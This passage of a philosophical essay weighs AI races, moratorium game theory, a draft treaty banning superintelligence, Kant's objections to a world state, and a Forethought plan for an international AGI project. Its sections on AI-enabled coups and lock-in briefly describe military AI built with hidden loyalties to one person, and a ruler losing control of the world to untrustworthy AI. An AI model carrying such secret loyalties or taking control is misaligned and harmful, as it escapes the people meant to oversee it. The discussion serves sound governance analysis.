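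On this view, a government has some duties whatever its rivals do. It should offer terms that a rival could accept, agree to the same inspections as its rivals, and help develop ways to verify compliance. A state that has rejected every international scheme in advance can hardly excuse itself by saying that nobody else would comply. The condition also justifies less than racers suppose. Fear of a Chinese lead may justify America in keeping level with China, or in sabotaging a Chinese attempt at dominance. It justifies getting decisively ahead only if keeping level is impossible, as it might be if the intelligence explosion were so fast that a lead of a few weeks would be decisive.

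But a conditional duty is easy to evade. The US and Chinese governments can each say the other is cheating, and each may believe it. Whether the duty ever takes effect depends on what they want and what each can find out about the other.

The philosophers Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, are hopeful about this. They compare competition over AI to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best by hunting the stag if the others will too. Their main reason is that one country's use of an AI model does not prevent another from using it. This is a good reason to expect gains from trade and from preventing accidents together, but it does not apply to dominance, since two states cannot both dominate each other. A race for dominance is a stag hunt only if the race itself is dangerous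 enough to frighten both states.

### When a moratorium would pay

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how frightened two governments that care only about their own interests would have to be to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. The possible outcomes have these values for each state:

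- winning safely is worth 1;
- losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, so that if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing;
- losing control of the AI is worth −*C* to both states, whoever built it.

Roussel and colleagues put the risk that a racing state loses control if it wins at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers that they admit are very uncertain. A state that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to win. They also use σ to measure how unsure everyone is about what building superintelligence would take. When σ is small, a little extra speed makes a big difference to who wins.

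Suppose two equally matched states have *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, the racing state's chance of winning rises to 82%. Suppose also that *C* = 2, meaning that losing control is twice as far below defeat in value as victory is above it. The paper's formulas give a state the following values for each combination of choices.

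| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| This state races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state should do what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing. This situation is called a stag hunt. Other values of *C* produce different situations, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. The ranges in the next table come from their formulas, again with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

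| World | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | both race | equal states, *C* below 1.6 |
| Trust | both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | equal states, *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | both pause | equal states, *C* above 8.9 |
| Subversion | the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | the frontrunner would win nine times in ten, *C* from 1.0 to 3.7 |

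So a moratorium can be in both states' interest if they are afraid enough of losing control. When there is less to win, less fear is enough. If *W* falls to 0.7, equal states can sustain a pause once *C* reaches 0.8. More uncertainty also helps, because neither side can count on winning by sprinting.

A threshold of 1.6 seems easy to meet, since most people would probably put human extinction much further below defeat than that. But a government that thinks Chinese or American rule would be nearly as bad as extinction has a *C* close to zero, and will race. A government that doubts the 15% figure may race too. If it put the risk from racing at 5%, the threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9.

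Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite the open letters and polls of 2023, that year's AI safety summit in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This evidence is rather dated for a paper from May 2026. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in September 2026 he mocked the fear at the UN. The channel he and Xi agreed on a few days later suggests he takes accidents more seriously than his speech implied, though not seriously enough to slow down.

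The model also suggests equality helps. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners peaks when the two states are evenly matched, but by their formulas this is true only of the frontrunner. The laggard's temptation grows as it falls further behind, because it has less to lose by gambling. A mutual pause can hold between equals if *C* is at least 1.6, but *C* must be at least 3.7 if one side would win nine times in ten. This fits what Zaidi and Dafoe suspected about the Baruch Plan, and it suggests a deal will get harder if one country gains a large lead.

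For cosmopolitans, though, Roussel and colleagues' model has a serious gap, because it gives selfish governments a reason not to race recklessly but no reason to renounce mastery. Even with a pause, one of the two states eventually builds superintelligence and wins, and the moratorium only means that it wins safely. If *W* is 1, the loser still gets nothing. The model also leaves out the nearly 80% of humanity who live in neither country.

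### Article XII

The 2025 draft agreement is closer to what cosmopolitans need, because nobody would be allowed to gain a decisive advantage while it was in force. It would forbid training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require permission for any above 10<sup>22</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared buildings under monitoring. Sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

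Research on better training methods would have to stop as well. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train now would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> in five years, too few to require permission.

A ban can become less feasible over time as well as more feasible. In 2025 the drafters thought that existing AI could not do much to advance superintelligence by itself, so inspectors could focus more on the training of new models than on the use of old ones. They warned that once AI could do a large part of AI research, inspectors would need to monitor its use too, which would be much more intrusive. AI agents now do a good deal of AI engineering, so a ban is probably harder to verify in December 2026 than it was in 2025, and it will be harder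 still in a year.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* ultimately relies on force. Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, they may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data center. The action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publicly explain what would make it stop, and may not annex territory or change the government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

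Article XII covers states that never joined the agreement and, under Article XV, states that leave it. Before withdrawing, a country must give a year's notice and either get rid of its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

International lawyers would object on at least two grounds. The drafters appeal to the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers armed attacks, and training a model is not one. A treaty also cannot normally take away the rights of states that have not agreed to it, including their right not to be attacked. The drafters could reply that the law developed around weapons that give some warning, and that a superintelligence might leave nobody able to defend themselves afterwards. That may be a reason to change the law, but governments also argue this way to justify preventive wars.

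Their precedents point to a more practical difficulty. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and an American-led campaign struck Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, endured the sanctions and built its bombs. Where force has worked, the target was much weaker than the attacker. If the United States or China broke the agreement, Article XII would permit other members to attack a nuclear power. Hardly any government would do that, and the violator would know it. The agreement could restrain the two strongest states only as long as each feared what the other would do.

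The drafters concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence. The channel between Trump and Xi might count as one.

### Inequality among the enforcers

The treaty would give control to the two countries closest to building superintelligence. It would be governed by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, which could admit others if they both agreed. Each could veto the decisions of the technical staff. Both would have to consent to an inspection of a suspicious site, so either could block inspections of its own sites. The two could amend the treaty for every member without anyone else's vote. A state that bombed a data center would have to justify itself to the council afterwards, but the United States or China could block any finding against itself. Malawi would have the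 same formal right as the United States to take Protective Actions, but it doesn't have the bombers to carry them out.

This brings back an inequality that cosmopolitans oppose. People in Lagos would live under rules that they had no part in making and that foreigners could enforce with missiles. But this inequality is smaller than the one the agreement is meant to prevent. The two guardians would be under the same ban as everyone else, and each would have good reason to watch the other. Neither could use a superintelligence to overpower Nigeria, because neither would have one. I think most cosmopolitans would easily choose an unfair ban that binds every state over a decisive advantage for one.

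The greater danger is that the guardians, the United States and China, might change their minds together. Since they could amend the treaty by themselves, they could one day lift the ban for their own laboratories and keep it for everyone else, so that it protected their shared monopoly.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the same proposal, spreads power more widely. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for states that the other members elect by region. Each seat has one vote, and eight votes can approve an inspection. Neither America nor China would have a veto, so the others could send inspectors to Texas or Shenzhen over their objections. This is much fairer, but that makes the two governments less likely to sign, and without them the treaty would not cover the most important laboratories.

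Smaller states also have some means of enforcement that do not depend on either power. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the speeches at the UN but wanted something more practical. His *Statement* (2026) urged every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and shut companies out of its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. Losing the whole European market would hurt a company but not a military project funded by its government, so this method works better against reckless companies than against a state seeking decisive advantage.

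Chips give outsiders more leverage over such a state. The 2025 agreement suggests that America and China could each hold a switch that permanently shuts down the other's chip clusters. A group of smaller countries could ask for a switch too, much as Bostrom proposed for his internationally owned company. The Netherlands, which signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, would be well placed to ask because it makes chipmaking machines.

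Nagel expected something like the two-power council. He thought that effective but unjust world institutions would come first, and that people would then demand justice from them, as subjects once did from kings. A cosmopolitan might therefore accept rule by two guardians as a stage on the way to something fairer. The Security Council is a discouraging precedent, because its founders gave five countries permanent seats with a veto in 1945, and more than eighty years later those seats are still permanent and still carry the veto.

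## The danger of a world state: Kant's Perpetual Peace

Nobody could control an authority strong enough to make the United States and China obey. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant faced a similar difficulty in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), a short essay in the form of a treaty. He argued that reason requires states to live under common laws, but thought that a single power ruling all of them would end in disaster.

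### Kant's treaty

Kant begins with what states must stop doing. No state may acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, because a state is a society of people, not property. Standing armies should gradually disappear, since each country tries to outdo its neighbors without limit.

Kant then sets three conditions for lasting peace. The first is that every state should be a republic, by which he means a representative government whose executive does not make the laws. He argues that citizens who have to fight a war and pay for it will think hard before starting one, whereas a king can declare war without giving up his feasts or hunts.

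Kant argued that the republics should form a league that would aim to end all wars, whereas a peace treaty ends only one. The league would have no power to make laws for its members or force them to obey. He hoped that one powerful republic would form its center and that other states would join voluntarily.

Kant's last condition is "cosmopolitan right", which he limits to hospitality. People may not treat a stranger who arrives peacefully as an enemy. They may turn him away if he will not die as a result, and he has no right to stay as their guest. Kant derives this right to visit from the shape of the earth. People cannot spread out forever on a sphere, so they must eventually put up with one another, and originally nobody had more right than anyone else to be in a particular place.

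Today's cosmopolitans ask for much more than hospitality, which would give the girl in Azerbaijan neither a share of AI's benefits nor a vote on who builds it. But Kant aimed the rule mainly at European colonizers, who he wrote saw no difference between visiting a country and conquering it. In India they brought in foreign troops on the pretext of setting up trading posts, then oppressed the inhabitants and stirred up wars between Indian states. He thought China and Japan were wise to restrict such visitors. By the same reasoning, a state would violate cosmopolitan right if it offered other countries AI services and then used its foothold to take over their governments.

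Kant admits that the league is second best. He argues that reason requires states, like individuals, to give up their lawless freedom and accept laws that bind them all. They would then form a "state of peoples" that would grow until it included everyone. But states do not want this, so they reject in practice what is right in theory. Kant therefore offers a growing league as the "negative surrogate" for "a world republic", and warns that war could break out again at any time.

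### One power that absorbs the rest

Kant thought that independent states without a league live in a permanent state of war. He still preferred this to a "universal monarchy", in which one power outgrows the others and absorbs them. As a government's territory expands, he wrote, its laws lose force, and "a soulless despotism" destroys the seeds of good before it collapses into anarchy. But he added that every ruler would like to achieve peace by governing the whole world himself.

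Kant's warning combines several objections, the most explicit of which is about distance. In his day a letter from London took about half a year to reach Calcutta, so a governor who disliked an order could protest and wait a year for the answer. Officials far from the capital did largely as they pleased, and their subjects could not rely on the law.

Kant also valued the differences between peoples. He thought nature used language and religion to keep them apart, which causes hatred and war at first, but that as peoples become more cultivated they gradually agree on principles while still competing vigorously. A universal monarchy, he argued, would bring peace only by draining everyone's energy, in "the graveyard of freedom". Somin (2017), an American law professor, gives a modern version of this objection in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*. Countries now compete for workers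 and investment and copy each other's successes, but a world government would have no other government to compete with or copy. Somin favors nearly open borders and considers nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world, so his objection does not rest on national pride.

He also objects that no country would exist outside a world state, a point Kant leaves largely unstated. Refugees from a bad world government would have nowhere to go. Free countries have also helped end tyrannies elsewhere, by defeating Nazi Germany and by showing Eastern Europeans another way to live.

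Finally, Kant thought it wrong to unite peoples against their will, however well the conqueror governs. He compared a state to a tree with its own roots, and argued that grafting it onto another state treats a whole people as a thing. His ban covers purchase as well as conquest, so a state that AI had made enormously rich would be wrong to buy Malawi's independence from its government, even at a generous price.

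### Whether Kant rejected every world state

Most readers have thought that Kant rejected a world state. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that they confuse a universal monarchy, in which one state absorbs the rest, with a world federation, which states choose to join while keeping their own governments. She thinks Kant condemned only the monarchy and kept the federation as his ideal. In her reading, a league of states would keep the peace long enough for its members to improve internally and agree on basic principles, after which they could freely found a federation.

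Kant allowed individuals without a government to force each other into one, because he thought even a bad state better than none, but he did not allow states to force each other into a union. Kleingeld argues that the cases differ because states already have laws, which a forced union might destroy, and because the strongest state would set the terms. She adds that even a union imposed for people's own good would override their right to govern themselves. People may want to be rid of their dictator without wanting to join the liberator's empire. She mentions the failed attempts of revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States to impose their own systems on others. Her argument applies directly to a benevolent state with decisive AI advantage, which is hard to rule out with the welfare argument.

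*In Defense of Kant's League of States* (Mikalsen, 2010) argues that the league was Kant's final goal and not a step towards something stronger. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, published two years after *Perpetual Peace*, Kant contrasted his congress of states, which its members could dissolve at any time, with the United States, whose constitution makes the union permanent. This suggests that he did not want even a federal world state.

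Mikalsen also denies that states need a world police force to treat each other justly. Individuals need a state partly because without one they can't be sure that others will respect their property. Following the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, Mikalsen says that a state's territory is more like a person's body than their property, and people may defend their bodies without waiting for the police. States do lack a judge to decide who is attacking whom and where borders run, but a voluntary court could serve as one. This reasoning is more convincing when states can defend themselves, and Ghana would have little ability to resist a country with decisive AI advantage, even if it had the right to.

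Some philosophers go much further than Kleingeld. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka read Kant's later book as allowing states to force others into a common state. Mikalsen replies that the passages they cite deal mostly with other questions, such as when a government may send its citizens to war. Thomas Carson argued in 1988 that the great powers could agree on a world state and compel everyone else to join. Kleingeld calls this despotic, and she would presumably say the same of two AI superpowers that imposed a government on the world.

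Wyrębska-Đermanović (2019), in *The World Republic, The State of States or The League of Nations*, blames the contradictory readings on Kant's vagueness. Kleingeld's reading fits the essay on peace better, since Kant says there that the world republic is right in theory, but the later book gives more support to Mikalsen's. Scholars also disagree about the earlier texts. Kleingeld thinks Kant wanted a league with coercive powers in 1784 and then changed his mind, but Katz (2018), in *Kant's 'Bund'*, argues that Kant meant a voluntary league all along. Kleingeld and Mikalsen agree on the important point for AI, which is that no state may force the others under its rule.

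### Rawls, Wendt and Cabrera

John Rawls relied on Kant's warning in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his book on international justice. He wrote that a world government would be either a global despotism or "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife" as regions fought for their freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) quotes the passage and lists several other liberal philosophers who reject a world state. Kleingeld complains that Rawls used Kant's authority to avoid discussing a world federation.

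Rawls also changed Kant's argument slightly by treating despotism and disorder as alternatives, whereas Kant had predicted that despotism would come first and then fall into disorder. The difference matters if technology can prevent the disorder, because Kant's despotism would then have no end.

Size alone does not seem to make a state collapse or turn into a soulless despotism. India has more people than the whole world had in 1795, and it has done neither. But unlike a world state, India has neighbors, and its people can emigrate. Reinhold Niebuhr, who criticized plans to hand over the atomic secret in 1945, worried less about size than about loyalty. He thought that a world government without a genuine world community behind it would have to rule by authoritarian means.

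The American political scientist Alexander Wendt made the best-known prediction of a world state, arguing in 2003 that one was inevitable. *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt 2015) cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago. There are now fewer than 200, and Wendt guesses that they will come under one authority in another 100 or 200 years.

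Wendt gives two causes that push states toward a world state. Rivals copy each other's weapons, so wars between equals become more and more destructive, until fighting one is national suicide. People also fight for recognition of who they are, and only an order that recognizes everyone can be stable. He has also made a moral argument close to the all-affected principle. The American invasion killed thousands of Iraqis, and neither they nor their families could hold the American government to account.

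Wendt's argument about weapons depends on rivals being able to copy them. A state with decisive AI advantage would have weapons that nobody else could copy in time. It might then unite the world much sooner than Wendt expects, through the conquest that Kant condemned and without recognizing anyone else.

Luis Cabrera, another political scientist, argues from justice in *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004) that a world of sovereign states will never reliably protect poor people's rights, because leaders answer to their own citizens and rich countries can always refuse to share. He wants states to integrate gradually, somewhat as the European Union did, until democratic institutions have authority over the whole world. Pavel Dufek agrees in *Moral Cosmopolitanism* that the strong duties of justice many cosmopolitans defend require a coercive global body much like a state. If Cabrera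 and Dufek are right, moral cosmopolitanism is harder to separate from institutional cosmopolitanism than Pogge supposed. But their argument is mostly about sharing wealth, and people can object to one state overpowering all the others without supporting worldwide taxation.

### Distance without disobedience

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton must be able to control the most important features of its domain and prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Kant's universal monarchy would not qualify, since he expected it to fall apart. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks it quite likely that a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton. He sees advantages in this, because a singleton could end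 arms races and stop anyone from releasing a dangerous technology, but nobody would be able to correct a bad one.

A simple model of an administration shows why Kant expected a world state to collapse, and why AI might prevent it. Suppose each official supervises ten people and carries out nine-tenths of every order. A country of 10 million people needs seven levels of supervision, so 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48%, of an order reaches the bottom. A world of 8.2 billion needs ten levels, and only 35% gets through. If AI systems replace the officials and carry out 99.9% of each order, 99% gets through even at the scale of the world. The model is crude, but it shows that distance weakens law mostly because orders must pass through more people. Copies of one AI system could apply the same rule in Lima and Lagos at the same time, without taking bribes or pursuing private ambitions.

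Translation software weakens the language barrier, one of the barriers that Kant thought nature had put between peoples. An administration that can work in every language can govern every people and read their mail. It could also tailor its rules to each place and let people keep their different customs. But they would keep them only with its permission, and no independent government could show that a different policy worked better. The software also helps peoples understand each other, which Kant thought would lead them to a voluntary peace.

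AI could also remove the usual ways that tyrannies end. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical causes of a totalitarian state's collapse. A regime that ruled the world would have no foreign enemies. Resistance usually succeeds only when soldiers or police decline to crush it. On 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces held back. Robots would carry out an order to attack such a march unless they had been built to refuse it.

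Succession is a harder problem for a dictator, because somebody has to take over when he dies. In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that foreign rivals make it worse. To keep up with freer countries, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas, which may destroy their faith in the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had travelled in Western Europe before he came to power, is a plausible example. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, and if its founder left power to an AI system trained to follow his wishes, it would not need a human successor.

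Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the book chapter that post was about, he said his estimate would fall to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rise to 25% if only one remained. He admits these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he thinks the risk depends on whether other independent countries exist.

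*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) concludes that, with AGI, a dominant institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. Institutions drift today because people die, forget, and reinterpret what their founders wrote. Computers, however, can copy a file for centuries without an error. A regime could therefore preserve its founding AI systems exactly, store copies in many places, and consult them whenever a question arose about what the founders wanted. A despotic world state that did this would not collapse into the anarchy that, in Kant's account, at least puts an end to despotism.

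Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. The risk over a century is about 63%, not the 37% he gives, which is the chance that democracy survives. How bad this is depends on whether democracy can come back. If a world dictatorship has a 3% chance each year of giving way to democracy, the world spends 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or a quarter, of its time under dictatorship in the long run. If AI reduces the chance of recovery to 0.01% a year, the share rises to 99%.

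The same tools might instead reduce the 1% risk. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could preserve good institutions as easily as bad ones, and a perfectly loyal AI police force might defend a free constitution against every would-be dictator. But it would also defend that constitution's mistakes. If someone had locked in Kant's political ideas, for example, women and servants would still have no vote.

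Despotism might not last so long. *Stable totalitarianism* ranks the problem somewhat below the most urgent ones because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, both of which are unlikely. But a decisive AI advantage would make both much easier. Lasting despotism also requires AI that reliably does what its owner wants, which no developer can yet guarantee. A dictator who relied on untrustworthy AI might lose control of the world to it, which would not help his subjects.

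### A dominant state and a global authority

Kant's description of a monarch who conquers the world fits a state with decisive AI advantage at least as well as a reformed UN. The objections that a world state would threaten diversity and leave nowhere outside its rule apply to both. The objection to conquest applies mainly to the dominant state, because countries could in principle create a global authority by agreement. An American or Chinese world order would therefore have every fault of a world state and also lack consent.

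Aschenbrenner might reply that America, unlike a universal monarch, has elections and courts. These restrain what the government does to Americans, but people in Lagos cannot vote in the elections and can seldom use the courts. Decisive advantage might also weaken those restraints. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. Past plotters needed thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, but advanced AI could do most of those people's work. A head of state might deploy military AI that obeys him personally, an engineer might hide a secret loyalty in systems the army later buys, or a few people might get sole use of the strongest models and plan a coup with them. If the country already had decisive advantage over all others, whoever seized its government would also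 gain control over the rest of the world.

Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards such as building military AI to obey the law rather than any one person, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. These would also be sensible in a global authority, since plotters could seize it just as they could seize a state.

In *A Leap into Darkness*, Smith (2013) uses an example to explain when such power is acceptable. People work in the fields and return each evening to a fortified building whose only door locks automatically. A man in a sealed office can open it by pressing a button. He does so conscientiously every day, but he could stop whenever he liked, so Smith says the man dominates them. In another version, the residents can vote to replace him. The door opens just as often, but they are freer because he has to answer to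 them.

A dominant state would have unchecked power over other countries, however well it treated them, because nobody could remove it. A global authority could avoid this problem if its members could dismiss its leaders even when those leaders did not want to go. But an authority that controlled the only superintelligence could hold elections and ignore the result. Smith is pessimistic about the existing proposals because he finds that Kant's league, Rawls's society of peoples and the world state all either leave domination in place or cannot come about without damaging the just relations that some countries have already achieved at home.

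### Power over one technology

Supporters of an AI treaty can answer that they do not want a world state. Rawls defined world government as a single regime with the powers that central governments normally have. A body that licenses data centers would not have powers such as taxing people or running schools. Rawls also accepted that international organizations might impose sanctions, and in grave cases even use military force, against governments that abuse human rights. Under Pogge's layered sovereignty, too, a world body could have final authority over some matters and states over others. The Universal Postal Union, which has set rules for international mail since 1874, is an example of a world body with limited authority that has not led to despotism.

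Control of advanced AI, unlike control of the mail, may bring control of armies, so Wendt's definition of a world state is more useful here than Rawls's. Wendt's world state would control only organized violence, and countries could even keep their armies as long as they used force only with collective permission. If AI determines who wins wars, an authority over AI alone might be a world state in this sense. That depends largely on whether the authority would use superintelligence or only stop others from building it.

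| What the AI authority does | Could it overpower its members? | Is it a world state? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects data centers and reports violations, leaving members to respond | No | No, by either definition |
| Decides when members may use force against a violator | Only with its strongest members' help | No, unless its control extends to other uses of force |
| Runs the world's only superintelligence | Probably | By Wendt's definition, in practice; by Rawls's, as soon as it chose to govern |

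Many people who sign appeals for a ban on superintelligence probably imagine something like the first row. The 1946 plan for an authority that would own the uranium mines and bomb-making plants was closer to the third row. Forethought suggests that the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone intending it. Kant's objection is much stronger against an authority that holds the dangerous technology than against one that prevents anyone from having it.

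An international body with limited powers may not stay limited. Somin observes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have greatly expanded their power over time, especially in crises. American federal spending was under 3% of national output before the First World War and is over 20% today. He thinks a body that never called itself a world government might be more dangerous than one that did, because voters would be slower to notice that it had become one.

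AI gives particular reasons to expect such growth. Inspectors will have to watch more people as training methods improve. AI may also help people make other weapons, and Bostrom's case for worldwide surveillance would cover those too. He says the strength of this case depends on how likely such dangerous inventions are, in a passage quoted in a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post critical of him. He also acknowledges the risk of tyranny. The historian Michael Bess names climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI as dangers that need planet-wide instruments. Four separate authorities might watch each other, but a single body in charge of all four dangers would be hard to distinguish from a government.

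The political scientist Daniel Deudney recommends a "negarchic" order, in which states restrain each other and nobody has supreme command. The switches that would let countries shut down each other's chip clusters fit this idea well, as does the Acheson-Lilienthal report's plan to spread atomic plants among several countries. An authority could also expire every ten years unless its members renewed it, although a country that expected it to lapse would have good reason to prepare for a race.

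Kant's safeguard was that members could leave the league. An AI ban seems unable to allow this, because a country that left and built superintelligence might overpower everyone who stayed. This is why the 2025 draft agreement sets harsh terms for countries that leave or never join. A Kantian could still defend some use of force against them, because stopping a country from building one machine is different from making it join a union. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant counted a neighbor's "menacing increase" in power among the threats that may justify defensive force, although he had in mind the acquisition of territory. On this view, other countries could stop a project about to give one state mastery over them, but they could not take over that state's government or make it join the authority. Mikalsen points out that states need a common judge because they may honestly disagree about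 which acts are aggressive and which are defensive. If each government decided for itself which foreign data centers were a menace, the strongest could bomb its competitors' data centers and keep its own.

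## A coalition instead of the whole world: Forethought's proposal for an AGI project

The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider what follows if some project builds superintelligence in *AGI and World Government*, a January 2026 research note for Forethought. They think the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world, so it matters a great deal who sits on its board. They would prefer several democracies to either a single country or the whole world. They call the note work in progress, hold its conclusions weakly, and claim only that this scenario counts in favor of their design, which other considerations could outweigh.

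### How an AI project could become a government

Whoever builds an AGI has to decide what it will obey. The project would probably write a constitution for it, and Forethought expects the project's governing board to make the final decision when the text was unclear or needed changing. The board would therefore control that AGI and every later system the project built. A large enough intelligence explosion would give the board a decisive strategic advantage, unless other governments acted quickly. The board might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and sabotage anyone who tried to catch up. People everywhere would be subject to its decisions, even though nobody had intended to create a world government.

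All this assumes that the AGI obeys its owners and that the intelligence explosion is fast, long and concentrated in one project. MacAskill and Hadshar say only that nobody can rule this out. They add that a company is the least likely builder to end up in charge, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Other countries could restrain a single government by threatening war, or by withholding parts for chip factories until it shared the model. A coalition would be harder to restrain, since it could include the entire chip supply chain and would have fewer possible opponents.

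Forethought recommends a coalition because its members can check one another, but a coalition is also better placed than any other AGI builder to overpower everyone else, which is awkward for a cosmopolitan. People outside the coalition could see it as a form of Kant's universal monarchy, ruled by a group instead of one monarch.

### Who would run it

MacAskill and Hadshar want governments in charge of the project because company boards aren't designed to hold political power, and a chief executive might outwit the board and become a dictator. They want several governments because one might turn authoritarian. *AGI and World Government* illustrates this with a simple model in a footnote. If any one democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses, and a takeover needs four such leaders to act together, the chance falls to 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%.

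The model treats the four leaders as independent of one another, but one economic crisis can bring authoritarians to power in several countries at once. If there were even a 5% chance of this happening in all four countries, the risk would be about 5%, roughly thirty times the model's figure.

MacAskill gives a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Other countries and large companies could buy another 23%, and the last 10% would go to all countries that stop training frontier models themselves. Countries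 would vote in proportion to their equity, but companies could not vote. China could buy equity, whereas Amodei's coalition of democracies would try to stay ahead of China.

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. *Forethought series*, an introduction to the notes, describes this as letting it "call the shots day to day". Major decisions, such as what the AI should obey and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. An American president with authoritarian impulses would therefore need the support of five other founders for major decisions, but none for everyday ones. Every founder would also have access to switches that shut down the project's data centers, half of which would be in America. If possible, each would also hold a piece of the encrypted model. The nine founders would together hold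 67% of the equity, just over two-thirds, so the rest of the world could not outvote them if they agreed.

### Intelsat and the promise to renegotiate

MacAskill took the plan's main features from Intelsat, the organization that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but it wanted to win goodwill abroad during the Cold War. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members received votes based on their long-distance telephone traffic, which for the United States included calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and new members could never push its share below 50.5%.

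For important decisions, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans had to persuade at least one European country. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Intelsat covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The founders had also promised to replace these rules, and they did. Agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, however much of the traffic was American. This is good evidence that a dominant state may accept a temporary majority and later give it up. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could wait for a better deal. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance grows.

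MacAskill's draft treaty would require a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If the intelligence explosion took one year, the founders could have had superintelligence for four years by the time those negotiations ended. Outsiders would do better with a deadline before AGI, while they could still withhold chips or access to their markets.

Within a month of Congress authorizing the project, the Americans had also decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because those countries would probably have wanted one vote each.

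### Votes that stay fixed while populations change

Forethought rejects one vote per country as well. MacAskill and Hadshar say this would give around 100 small countries at least 100 times America's voting power per person, though the number of such countries is closer to 60 if only UN members are counted. They also reject one vote per person, because after AGI a country might take control of the project by multiplying its population very quickly, either with artificial wombs and robot child-rearers or by granting citizenship to digital minds. They would therefore set each country's voting weight at the start and keep it fixed.

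Forethought admits that fixed votes could drift far from population. Suppose three countries, A, B and C, begin with 100 million people and 100 votes between them. Over the next 30 years, A's population shrinks a little, B's doubles every ten years, and C's stays the same.

| Country | People at the start | Fixed votes | People after 30 years | Votes after a recount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | 60 | 50 million | 17 |
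| B | 30 million | 30 | 240 million | 80 |
| C | 10 million | 10 | 10 million | 3 |

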